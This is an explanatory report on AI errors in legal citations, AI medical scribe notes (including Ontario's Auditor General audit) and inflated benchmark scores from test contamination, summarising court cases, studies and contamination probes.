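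Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, replied that the company's own tests showed accuracy of about 90% on the questions customers ask, and that the study included kinds of question the company rarely saw. Magesh and colleagues accept that their rate is not an estimate for all legal queries. They designed a hard test to find out whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, as some vendors claimed. But the tools were most accurate on the questions with false assumptions, which are among the least typical of a lawyer's work, so removing those questions would not have raised the measured accuracy. As with ChatGPT conversations, only the company holds a representative sample of real queries, which could settle the disagreement.

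The results date from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards. In October 2025, *VLAIR*, a report by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, compared ChatGPT and three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with a group of lawyers on 200 research questions. Both ChatGPT and the legal tools were more accurate than the lawyers, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The legal tools were better than ChatGPT at supporting their answers with suitable sources.

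This suggests that AI research had improved a good deal, or at least that lawyers also make many mistakes. The evaluation provides little evidence about the largest vendors. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that key companies stayed out and that at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private. If vendors can withhold bad results, the published results will make the market look better than it is.

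### False citations from the Crown Prosecution Service

Professional review, which should catch a tool's errors, took eight months to do so in a 2026 extradition case. Romania wanted two people returned from Britain to serve short prison sentences. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which acted for the Romanian courts, argued that an old ruling on such sentences still applied. It cited later cases as proof, but two of them, *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*, did not exist.

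In his judgment in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (2026), Mr Justice Sweeting traces how false citations spread. A CPS lawyer failed to check the first document containing them, dated 3 June 2025. Nine days later a junior barrister repeated them in another document. In September another judge read the papers and allowed the appeals to go ahead without noticing the problem. In February 2026, shortly before the hearing, lawyers on both sides finally found that they could not locate the cases. The junior barrister raised the matter with the CPS, and the other side did so independently soon afterwards.

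The barrister Matthew Lee, quoted in Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, pointed out that a citation looks more trustworthy each time it reappears, because later readers assume someone has already checked it. The CPS also gave the court a wrong account of who had found the error, and corrected that account in June.

The false citations did not affect the result. Sweeting agreed with the CPS that the old ruling still applied and dismissed the appeals. The CPS said the citations had probably come from AI but blamed the lawyer's failure to check them. Managers then reviewed 78 other cases by the same lawyer and found no similar problem. That is reassuring, but the review was internal, and even if the 78 cases were a random sample, a true error rate of nearly 4% could still produce no errors among them by chance.

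Partial checks can give false confidence too. In an Australian murder case, defence lawyers confirmed the first few citations in a document and assumed the rest were sound, according to CBS News. The prosecutor checked none of them. The judge's staff found the invented citations when they tried to look them up.

### What courts have done about it

Lawyers had a duty to check their citations before chatbots existed. In US federal courts, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it, and Castel relied on that rule in *Mata*. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had also ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, according to Magesh and colleagues. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* reports that Florida's court rules now require filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

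Disclosure helps a judge identify filings that may need a closer look, but a lawyer can disclose the use of AI and still cite a fake case. A duty to verify applies however the error arose, and Florida's wording also appears to cover real cases that a lawyer cites inaccurately.

Penalties vary widely:

- One US judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and required a three-hour course on AI, but still granted part of the lawyer's motion, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).
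- Another barred a lawyer from a case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs over three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.
- In June 2026 a judge removed lawyers on both sides of a case after finding that both had used AI, as Amir (2026) reports in *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario*.

In England, Justice Victoria Sharp warned in June 2025 that presenting false material as genuine could be contempt of court or, in the worst cases, perverting the course of justice, which the Associated Press notes carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. The junior barrister's document in the CPS case dates from the same month. English courts have been gentler with people who have no lawyer. The Law Society of Ireland's *London court absolves mother after AI use* reports that the Court of Appeal held that they too must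 make sure the cases they cite are genuine, but found that a mother who had used AI had not intended to mislead.

There is little evidence on whether any of this works. The programmer Simon Willison had hoped in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that hope naive. Publicity and penalties clearly have not stopped invented citations, but the growing database has no denominator, so it cannot show whether such citations would otherwise be more common. Professional discipline also does not apply to self-represented people, who account for most of the cases.

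The audits of scientific references suggest a better test. Researchers could draw a random sample of filings each year, look up every authority, and compare courts that require verification with courts that do not. Software could do much of the lookup, since Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers free tools for checking citations against court records. But a lookup alone would miss errors like those in the *Mata* footnote.

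## Errors in AI-written medical notes: the Ontario audit

Doctors now use AI scribes to record visits and draft medical notes, which the doctors are supposed to check before the notes enter the patient's record. One national programme in Canada had supported more than 11.5 million patient encounters by June 2026, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026).

In May 2026 Ontario's Auditor General reported that all 20 AI scribes on the province's approved list had made errors in a pre-approval test. Each product had processed only two conversations, so the test gives little idea of how often scribes make errors in clinics. Larger studies give a better idea, but they don't establish how many of the errors doctors catch.

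### From conversation to note

Speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model rewrites the transcript as a structured note, with headings such as history, examination and plan. This takes about a minute for a 15-minute visit, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare. The doctor then edits the draft and signs it.

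An AI scribe can record only what someone says aloud, as the researcher Maxim Topaz pointed out in an interview carried by The Hospitalist, so a swelling that the doctor sees but doesn't mention will be missing from the draft. Scribes can also repeat interpreters' mistakes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two scribes processed simulated visits that contained 20 interpreter errors, and repeated 11 and 12 of them in the notes. Of the ten errors in interpreting what patients said, one scribe repeated eight and the other repeated all ten.

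The transcript may contain a misheard drug name or assign a remark to the wrong speaker. Even with a perfect transcript, the language model may omit something important, because it has to leave out most of the conversation. It may also add phrases nobody said, such as "no masses", because it has learned that they are common in notes of physical examinations. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found a related error in notes of telephone consultations. Some presented what the patient had said as findings from a physical examination, though none could have taken place.

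### Twenty products and two simulated visits

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had chosen its scribes. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, ran a competition to create a list of vendors from which doctors and other health professionals could buy, though they may also buy products that are not on the list. In the first stage, vendors declared that their products met certain requirements, such as producing comprehensive notes. In the second, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors sent back the notes their products generated, and medical professionals from the health organisations OntarioMD and Ontario Health assessed the notes.

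The auditors did not test the products themselves. They read the evaluators' comments on the 20 vendors that won approval, and counted the problems:

| Problem in the notes | Products, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Fabricated information or additions to the treatment plan | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Key mental-health details missing from at least one of the two notes | 17 |
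| Mental-health issues or key details about them missing from both notes | 6 |

The fabrications included referrals for therapy and orders for blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Some notes included "no masses found" or described the patient as anxious, although neither subject came up in the recordings. A false "no masses found" could be the more harmful of the two, because a later doctor may assume the patient has already been examined and not do an examination.

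Six of the 20 products (30%) left important mental-health details out of their notes on both recordings, and 17 (85%) did so on at least one. The report's chart of inaccuracies uses the lower figure, as does the C.D. Howe Institute's account of a later talk by the Auditor General, Shelley Spence. If the six are among the 17, then 23 of the 40 notes lacked such details.

### How little accuracy counted

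Supply Ontario scored the bids out of 530 points. The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points, about 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159. Approval required 371 points, with no minimum for accuracy, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still be approved. The average approved vendor scored 405 points, including 12 for accuracy, and would have passed by 22 points without them.

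The vendors also generated their notes offline and unobserved. They signed a statement that they had not edited the results, but the Auditor General of Ontario points out that a vendor could have run the recordings several times or altered the notes. Either would have made the vendor's product look better, so this weakness can't explain the poor results.

The Auditor General recommended that in future Supply Ontario give accuracy, security and bias more weight, set minimum scores for them and require live demonstrations. The Auditor General also recommended that scribes require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note, but did not explicitly recommend a new accuracy test of the 20 products already on the list.

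Supply Ontario refused to change the weights. It argued that the mandatory requirements and the scored criteria together gave enough weight to accuracy, security and bias. This is a weak defence for accuracy, because vendors themselves declared that they met the mandatory requirements. The agency did agree to set minimum scores, though in its reply it gave only security and privacy as reasons. It also agreed to consider live demonstrations and to find out whether future contracts could require doctors to confirm that they had reviewed the notes.

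Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, replied that the errors occurred while the province was deciding whether to use the scribes, not in appointments with patients. That is correct, and the audit contains no evidence that any patient was harmed. But the test was meant to predict how the products would perform in appointments, and the province approved them after seeing the results. The province's remaining safeguard was guidance from OntarioMD telling doctors to review every note, but the software did not require doctors to confirm that they had done so.

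### What two recordings can establish

One invented referral shows that a product can invent referrals, and a buyer could reasonably ask the vendor to fix the fault before going further. But two recordings are too few to estimate how often a product fabricates something. A product that does so in a quarter of its notes still has a 56% chance ($0.75^2$) of producing two notes without any fabrications. The 11 products with no recorded fabrications may therefore be no better than the nine that had them.

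Pooling the products gives 40 notes, but these cover only two conversations. If one recording contained a drug name that is easily misheard, 12 products could all have failed on that word, and perhaps none would have failed with a different drug. Two recordings also can't represent the range of patients in Ontario. The Auditor General notes that a scribe may misinterpret speakers with different accents, which is a case of distribution shift. The Auditor General also notes that Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe their precautions against bias but not to supply test results.

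An evaluator would need about 400 notes from different visits for each product to estimate an error rate of around 10% to within three percentage points. That is a lot of work for 20 products, but not for a few finalists. The estimate would still become outdated, because vendors update their software. The Ontario findings apply to products available up to the summer of 2025. Canada's later national programme, which supplied licences to about 10,000 clinicians, did include live demonstrations in its vendor tests.

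### Error rates in larger studies

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to write 450 notes across 18 experiments, each with 25 transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

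| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Share that were major | 44% | 17% |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The two percentages have different denominators, so the per-note figures are easier to compare. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for over three times as many major errors. About 30% of the hallucinations were negations, which contradicted something said in the consultation.

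Results also varied widely between experiments, which the averages don't show. In one experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with nine in an earlier experiment without the extra step. Those 54 were more than a quarter of all the hallucinations in the study. By contrast, the team revised one set of instructions over several rounds and cut major omissions from 61 to zero.

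Asgari and colleagues conclude that careful instructions can bring errors below the human rate, but they chose their best instructions by comparing results on a small set of consultations. Some of the improvement could therefore be overfitting to those conversations. Testing the instructions on new transcripts would show how much of the improvement remains. Most of the team worked at Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2024, preprint). The model they tested dates from 2023.

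*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 volunteer doctors at the University of California, Davis, used a commercial scribe in their ordinary work, for 7,545 notes. The doctors rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They reported omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5%, and misused or misattributed remarks from the visit in 9.3%. About two thirds of the rated drafts had no reported problem.

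In 19 of the 356 drafts, or 5.3%, a doctor rated an error as a serious risk to the patient if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. If the same rate held for the whole pilot, about 400 drafts contained an error this serious. The true number could easily differ, because the doctors did not rate a random sample and relied on memory instead of a recording. The results also leave out errors the doctors missed.

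In August 2026, Fox and colleagues reported on 565 notes that three commercial scribes had produced from 142 real and scripted consultations. They compared the notes with records of the consultations rather than relying on memory. Software flagged 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 were important enough to pursue. Two AI models from different families then tried to refute each of these, and 618 remained. At least one of the 618 appeared in 31.3% of the notes. Many concerned allergies and medication, and some notes gave the patient an invented identity.

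A panel of AI models can misjudge errors, and the error rate it finds depends heavily on how strict it is. Fox and colleagues found errors in between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes, depending on the standard they applied. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest is from Asgari and colleagues, who measured the share of sentences with hallucinations, and it would be much higher if they had measured the share of notes. Studies with similar counting rules can get similar results. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at UC Davis.

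### What clinicians report

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-week trial of an AI scribe at Gold Coast hospitals in Australia. Only 43 of the 100 participants answered a survey, and 47% of those, or about 20 people, said they had seen hallucinations, including medications, drug allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had discussed. About four of them said they saw hallucinations frequently. Of all respondents, 88% said the scribe produced good notes.

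The 47% is surprisingly low. The median participant used the scribe for two consultations a week, or about 32 over the trial. If 11.5% of drafts had contained a hallucination, as doctors at UC Davis reported, someone with 32 drafts would have had a 98% chance of receiving at least one. The Australian scribe may have made fewer errors, and many clinicians may have received hallucinations without noticing them.

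*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians in a Hawaii pilot gave 87% of 494 notes one of the top two accuracy ratings on a five-point scale. These ratings have the same limitation, because they reflect only the errors that clinicians found.

### Errors in notes written by people

Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per note written by doctors. They found 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per note for GPT-4, which looks slightly better, but the two studies used different reviewers and different counting rules.

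Direct comparisons of AI notes with doctors' notes have reached different conclusions. Before the Gold Coast trial began, the team ran the scribe silently in five clinics and compared 18 of its notes with the doctors' notes on the same visits. The AI notes scored 37.1 out of 40 for quality and the doctors' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised, but slightly less accurate. One clinician from the project team did the scoring, and 18 pairs are too few to show whether a small difference is real.

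A study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026 found the opposite. HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) reports that 30 people rated notes on five standardised cases by 11 AI scribes and 18 human note takers. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the AI notes were consistently worse, particularly in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. The human note takers may have written more carefully for a study than a doctor does between patients, which would explain why people did better here than on the Gold Coast.

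AI scribes could therefore write better notes than a rushed doctor but worse notes than a careful one. The kinds of error also differ. A tired doctor may forget to write down an allergy, but is unlikely to record a physical examination that never took place because the appointment was by telephone.

### Whether doctors notice wrong advice

An error in a draft does no harm if the doctor corrects it. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is encouraging, but a language model's inventions may be harder to catch because they usually read well, whereas a misheard word often makes a sentence look odd. The paper also notes that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to remember something that isn't on the page.

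There is little evidence on how well clinicians review notes drafted by AI scribes. In *From authoring to editing*, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) argued in October that published studies of scribes measure time and workload, but not whether clinicians catch errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* likewise found little work that compares real drafts with the notes doctors sign.

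Experiments on diagnosis provide indirect evidence. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The advice was accurate in all six cases for a randomly chosen half of the doctors, and contained deliberate errors in three cases for the rest.

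| | Accurate advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 20. These scores average all six cases, three of which contained errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points.

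The trial paper attributes the loss to automation bias, but doctors given flawed advice both saw wrong suggestions and missed the correct ones that the other group received. Without a third group that received no AI advice, the trial can't show how much each contributed. It does show that 20 hours of training did not enable doctors to make up for bad advice.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested whether warnings help doctors who use AI advice. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with serious errors planted in three. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with a numerical rating supplied by three other language models. Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a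 confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be quite small. Because they saw both kinds of warning together, the trial can't show which one helped.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

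Checking a note differs from all of these tasks because the doctor was at the visit, which should make an invented symptom easier to spot than a bad diagnosis of a fictional patient. But the doctor's memory of the visit fades with time. One doctor in the Gold Coast trial could not remember whether something in a draft had happened, and said "I'm just trusting what it wrote down".

### How much time doctors spend checking

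Hospitals adopt scribes largely to save doctors time, but careful checking uses up some of that time. In the Hawaii pilot, the clinicians who used the scribe the most spent 5.6 minutes per appointment on notes, down from 7.1. Their notes also grew by 7%, to about 6,100 characters. That is roughly 1,000 words, which would take four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In simulations reviewed in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft.

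Other studies also report modest savings. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes one in which average time per note fell from 5.1 to 4.2 minutes among 332 doctors. The scribe was producing only 15% of notes by the end, so other changes may have contributed. The same paper discusses a randomised trial at UCLA, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), which assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual methods. Doctors in the scribe groups used the tools in only about a third of visits and reported "occasional" clinically significant inaccuracies, which may have taken time to find and correct.

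These figures don't separate checking from other work on the note, so we can't tell from them how carefully doctors read. Checking a note against the full recording of a 15-minute visit would take about 15 minutes, far more than a scribe saves, so doctors have to rely on memory for most of the note. Trainees may be under the most pressure to skip the check. Raka and colleagues cite a study of 8,581 clinicians in which scribe users saved an average of 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled time, but trainee doctors saved 94. Trainees also have the least experience to draw on when a draft is wrong.

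Counting edits doesn't show how carefully doctors check the drafts. At UC Davis, doctors left 15% of 960 drafts unchanged, and in Hawaii the share was 21%. These drafts may have needed no correction, since most drafts at UC Davis had no reported problem. And a doctor who rewrites the treatment plan can still miss an invented allergy further up the page. The confirmation button that Ontario's Auditor General recommends wouldn't show how closely the doctor had read the note either, because it would only record a click. Raka and colleagues suggest a better measure for training, in which teachers plant known errors in notes of simulated visits and count how many the trainees correct. Hospitals could use the same method to measure how many errors their experienced doctors miss.

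## Test questions in the training data and inflated benchmark scores

A benchmark for language models works only if the models haven't already learned its answers. But many benchmarks are on the web, often with their answers, and can end up in training data. In November 2026 researchers reported that a recently released model could recite 158 of the 164 problems in a well-known programming test, along with the official solutions. The model scored 100% on that test.

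An inflated score is harder to spot than an invented court case, because every answer behind it may be correct. To find out whether a model worked out the answers or had memorised them, researchers have to search its training data, change the questions or prompt it to reproduce memorised text.

### Three ways to inflate a score

MBPP is a benchmark of short programming problems. One of them is to write a function that turns a list containing other lists into a single flat list. Training could raise a model's score on this problem in three ways:

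- Exact test items: the training data contains the problem word for word, perhaps with its official solution.
- Semantic duplicates: the training data contains the same task in a different form. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found a function in one model's training data that flattens lists by a different method and has a different description. A model that learns it can solve the MBPP problem.
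- Optimisation toward the test: the developer creates practice problems in the same style, or tunes the model to the answer format that the grader accepts, without using any of the test's own items.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a paper from the research groups Xinxu AI and GAIR, uses "benchleaking" for training on a benchmark's exact questions and "benchmaxxing" for optimising for the benchmark without them. A developer who generates thousands of practice problems will probably produce some semantic duplicates of test questions by accident. Practising on similar problems is also how a model gains real skill, so this practice makes a score misleading only if the skill doesn't extend beyond the test.

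### Rewriting the test

GSM8K is a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote a new set of matching problems, GSM1k, and kept it private. A model that has memorised GSM8K rather than learned arithmetic should score lower on GSM1k. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to 13% in model families such as Mistral.

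This method needs no access to the training data, but a fall in accuracy may only mean that the new questions are harder, as with the rebuilt ImageNet test. Comparing two averages also can't identify which questions a model has seen.

### Base models that recite the test

A newer method can identify test questions in the training data. Researchers usually test a base model by giving it a few solved examples and then a new question. The model continues the text with an answer, and the software stops it there. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks without this stopping rule and let them keep writing.

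A base model that keeps writing after its answer will naturally make up another question in the same format. Some of these models instead wrote out other questions from the test. After answering problem 66 of HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced the next four problems in order, with their official solutions. It also reproduced a typo from the original, "examble". On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote after one answer completely matched questions in the test.

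The team counted an item as leaked only if no part of it was in the prompt and the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the correct answer, apart from differences in capitals and spacing. Some older methods give a model half of a question and check whether it can supply the rest, which it might do by guessing, without having seen the question before.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
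|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A match can occur without leakage. All four models "leaked" between 12% and 15% of WinoGrande, but that test is made of paired sentences that differ in one word, so a model shown one sentence can write the other without having seen it in training. HumanEval has no such pairs, and the order of the recited problems suggests that ERNIE trained on a copy of the test itself. This doesn't show whether Baidu knew the copy was there. A result of 0% doesn't prove that a model's training data contained no test questions, because the model may have seen a question without reciting it under these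 conditions.

### Correcting the score

The team also recalculated each model's scores, marking every leaked item wrong and keeping the total number of items the same:

$$\text{corrected score}=\frac{\text{correct answers on items that did not leak}}{\text{all items}}$$

ERNIE solved all 164 HumanEval problems but recited 158 of them. Counting only the other six as solved lowers its score from 100% to 3.66% (6/164). DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 15 problems, and the same adjustment lowers its score from 76.4% to 67.8%.

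The corrected score is a lower bound on ability, because a model might have solved a leaked problem without having seen it. Any model that had memorised the same 158 problems would score at most 3.66% under this rule, however capable it was. The lower bound holds only if the probe found every leaked item. ERNIE also reproduced the questions, but not the exact official solutions, for three of the remaining six problems. If those three count as leaked, the score falls to 1.83%.

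A comparison of the items that leaked with those that did not gives a better idea of how much the leak helped. The paper's scores and leakage rates are enough to work this out for ERNIE:

| Benchmark | Original score | Corrected score | Accuracy on leaked items | Accuracy on the rest | DeepSeek's original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100% | 4% | 100% | 100% (six items) | 76% |
| OpenBookQA | 99% | 14% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
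| GSM8K | 91% | 17% | 92% | 86–87% | 84% |
| GPQA | 59% | 33% | 76% | 50% | 51% |

On GPQA, ERNIE got 76% of the leaked questions right and 50% of the others. The other three models scored about 50% on the whole test. If the two groups of questions are equally hard, the leak added about nine points to ERNIE's score, but the correction subtracted 26 points.

The leak seems to have made little difference on OpenBookQA. ERNIE may have been able to answer most of those questions anyway, as DeepSeek could without reciting any. The probe may also have missed some leaks. ERNIE reproduced the question in 18 of the 73 OpenBookQA items that the probe did not count as leaked, but not all the right options or the right answer.

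The correction also depends heavily on the matching rule. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with more thorough tests, but its official solutions can differ. Under the strict rule, 6% of HumanEval+ counted as leaked for ERNIE, and its corrected score was 79%. When only the question had to match, 99% counted as leaked and the corrected score fell to 1%.

ERNIE's average score across all 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. This shows that it had recited enough of the tests to make its lead untrustworthy, but not that it is the weakest of the four. Other researchers build on public base models like these, so a leak in one can also inflate the scores of models developed from it.

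### The same problem in different words

Developers try to remove test questions from training data, usually by searching for long runs of identical text. This finds exact copies but misses reworded questions. To see how many of these remain, Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's published training data. They covered all of the post-training data and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text.

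The team first converted every training example and test problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For each test problem, they took the training examples with the closest embeddings and used a language model to check whether each was a semantic duplicate, meaning that learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem.

Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The team considers both figures lower bounds, because it searched only a small part of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates that people had found.

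The judge's false alarms could instead inflate the figures. The team examined about a hundred close matches per problem, so if the judge wrongly accepted one match in a hundred, 63% of problems would seem to have a duplicate even if none did. A stronger model rechecked the accepted matches, which should have removed many of these mistakes. The MBPP result is secure because about 40% of its closest matches were duplicates, but the CodeForces figure is less certain.

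Standard filters removed few of the duplicates. The method used for GPT-3, which looks for 13 words in a row that also appear in the test, removed 6% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP duplicates. All the filters the team tried, combined, removed 11% and 0.6%. The search also found exact copies of about half of the ZebraLogic benchmark, a problem the Olmo team has since dealt with.

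### Better on the test but not beyond it

Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how much such duplicates raise a score. They split a benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both. If the model only memorised answers, its score should rise only on the half whose duplicates it had seen. They also tested it on a different benchmark from the same field to see whether it had learned something more general.

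On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, Olmo 3 started at 66%. After training on semantic duplicates of half the problems, it scored about 86% on both that half and the unseen half. Its score on the comparison test, TrueDetective, barely changed. Training on texts that were only similar to MuSR problems had little effect, so the gain came from the duplicates rather than the topic.

The model gets better at new questions from the same benchmark but not at related tasks, which the team calls "shallow generalization". It might have learned how MuSR puzzles are constructed, for example. A test like GSM1k, which uses new questions in the style of an existing benchmark, can reveal memorised answers but would not reveal shallow generalization, because the model would do better on the new questions too.

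In a more realistic experiment, the team estimated from the MBPP results that about four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test problem. It fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, and then did the same with 500 of them replaced by duplicates of MuSR problems, four for each of the 125 problems in the seen half. After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates scored higher than the others by these margins:

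| Model | Seen half | Unseen half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

These gains don't measure how inflated any published MuSR score is. The search had found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so the team used MBPP's duplicate rate instead, and MBPP's simple tasks are far more likely to appear in ordinary code. Part of Olmo 3's margin also came from the model trained without duplicates getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

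The evidence that the gains don't transfer is weaker than the evidence for the gains themselves. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where random guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. Programming was an exception, as duplicates of MBPP problems raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval from 55% to 67%, which suggests that the model had learned something useful about writing Python. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped even on the seen half.

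### When models only recite

A contamination experiment with much smaller models found no generalisation. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of models from scratch on clean text plus zero to 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as with none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped towards the maximum.

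The team then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. Accuracy fell to 0.04% or less, however many copies of the originals the models had been trained on. The models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics they could apply to a slightly different problem.

Memorised solutions were also fragile, because one wrong token can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised text. Sampling tokens more randomly cut the scores of the most contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, with the largest drops on long solutions. Further training on fresh text also weakened the effect of the copies, so score inflation from a leak early in training may partly fade.

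The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as Olmo 3 7B. Without contamination, the models could solve almost no MATH problems, so they had little skill for the solutions to improve. This may explain why the larger models in the MuSR experiments got better at unseen questions and these did not. The figure of 100 copies doesn't apply to commercial models either. That many copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text, but would make up less than 0.001% of a corpus of 30 trillion tokens, a size some developers now use.

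### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Contamination does more damage when the test itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a real problem report and the code from before the fix. The model must change the code to pass hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after engineers had screened the tasks for faults, and developers soon reported scores on it for most major models.

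In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. Its article *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision.

Many of the tests reject correct work. Engineers re-examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. In one task, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions. A programmer who fixed the problem correctly but chose another name would fail. A model that solved every task except the faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

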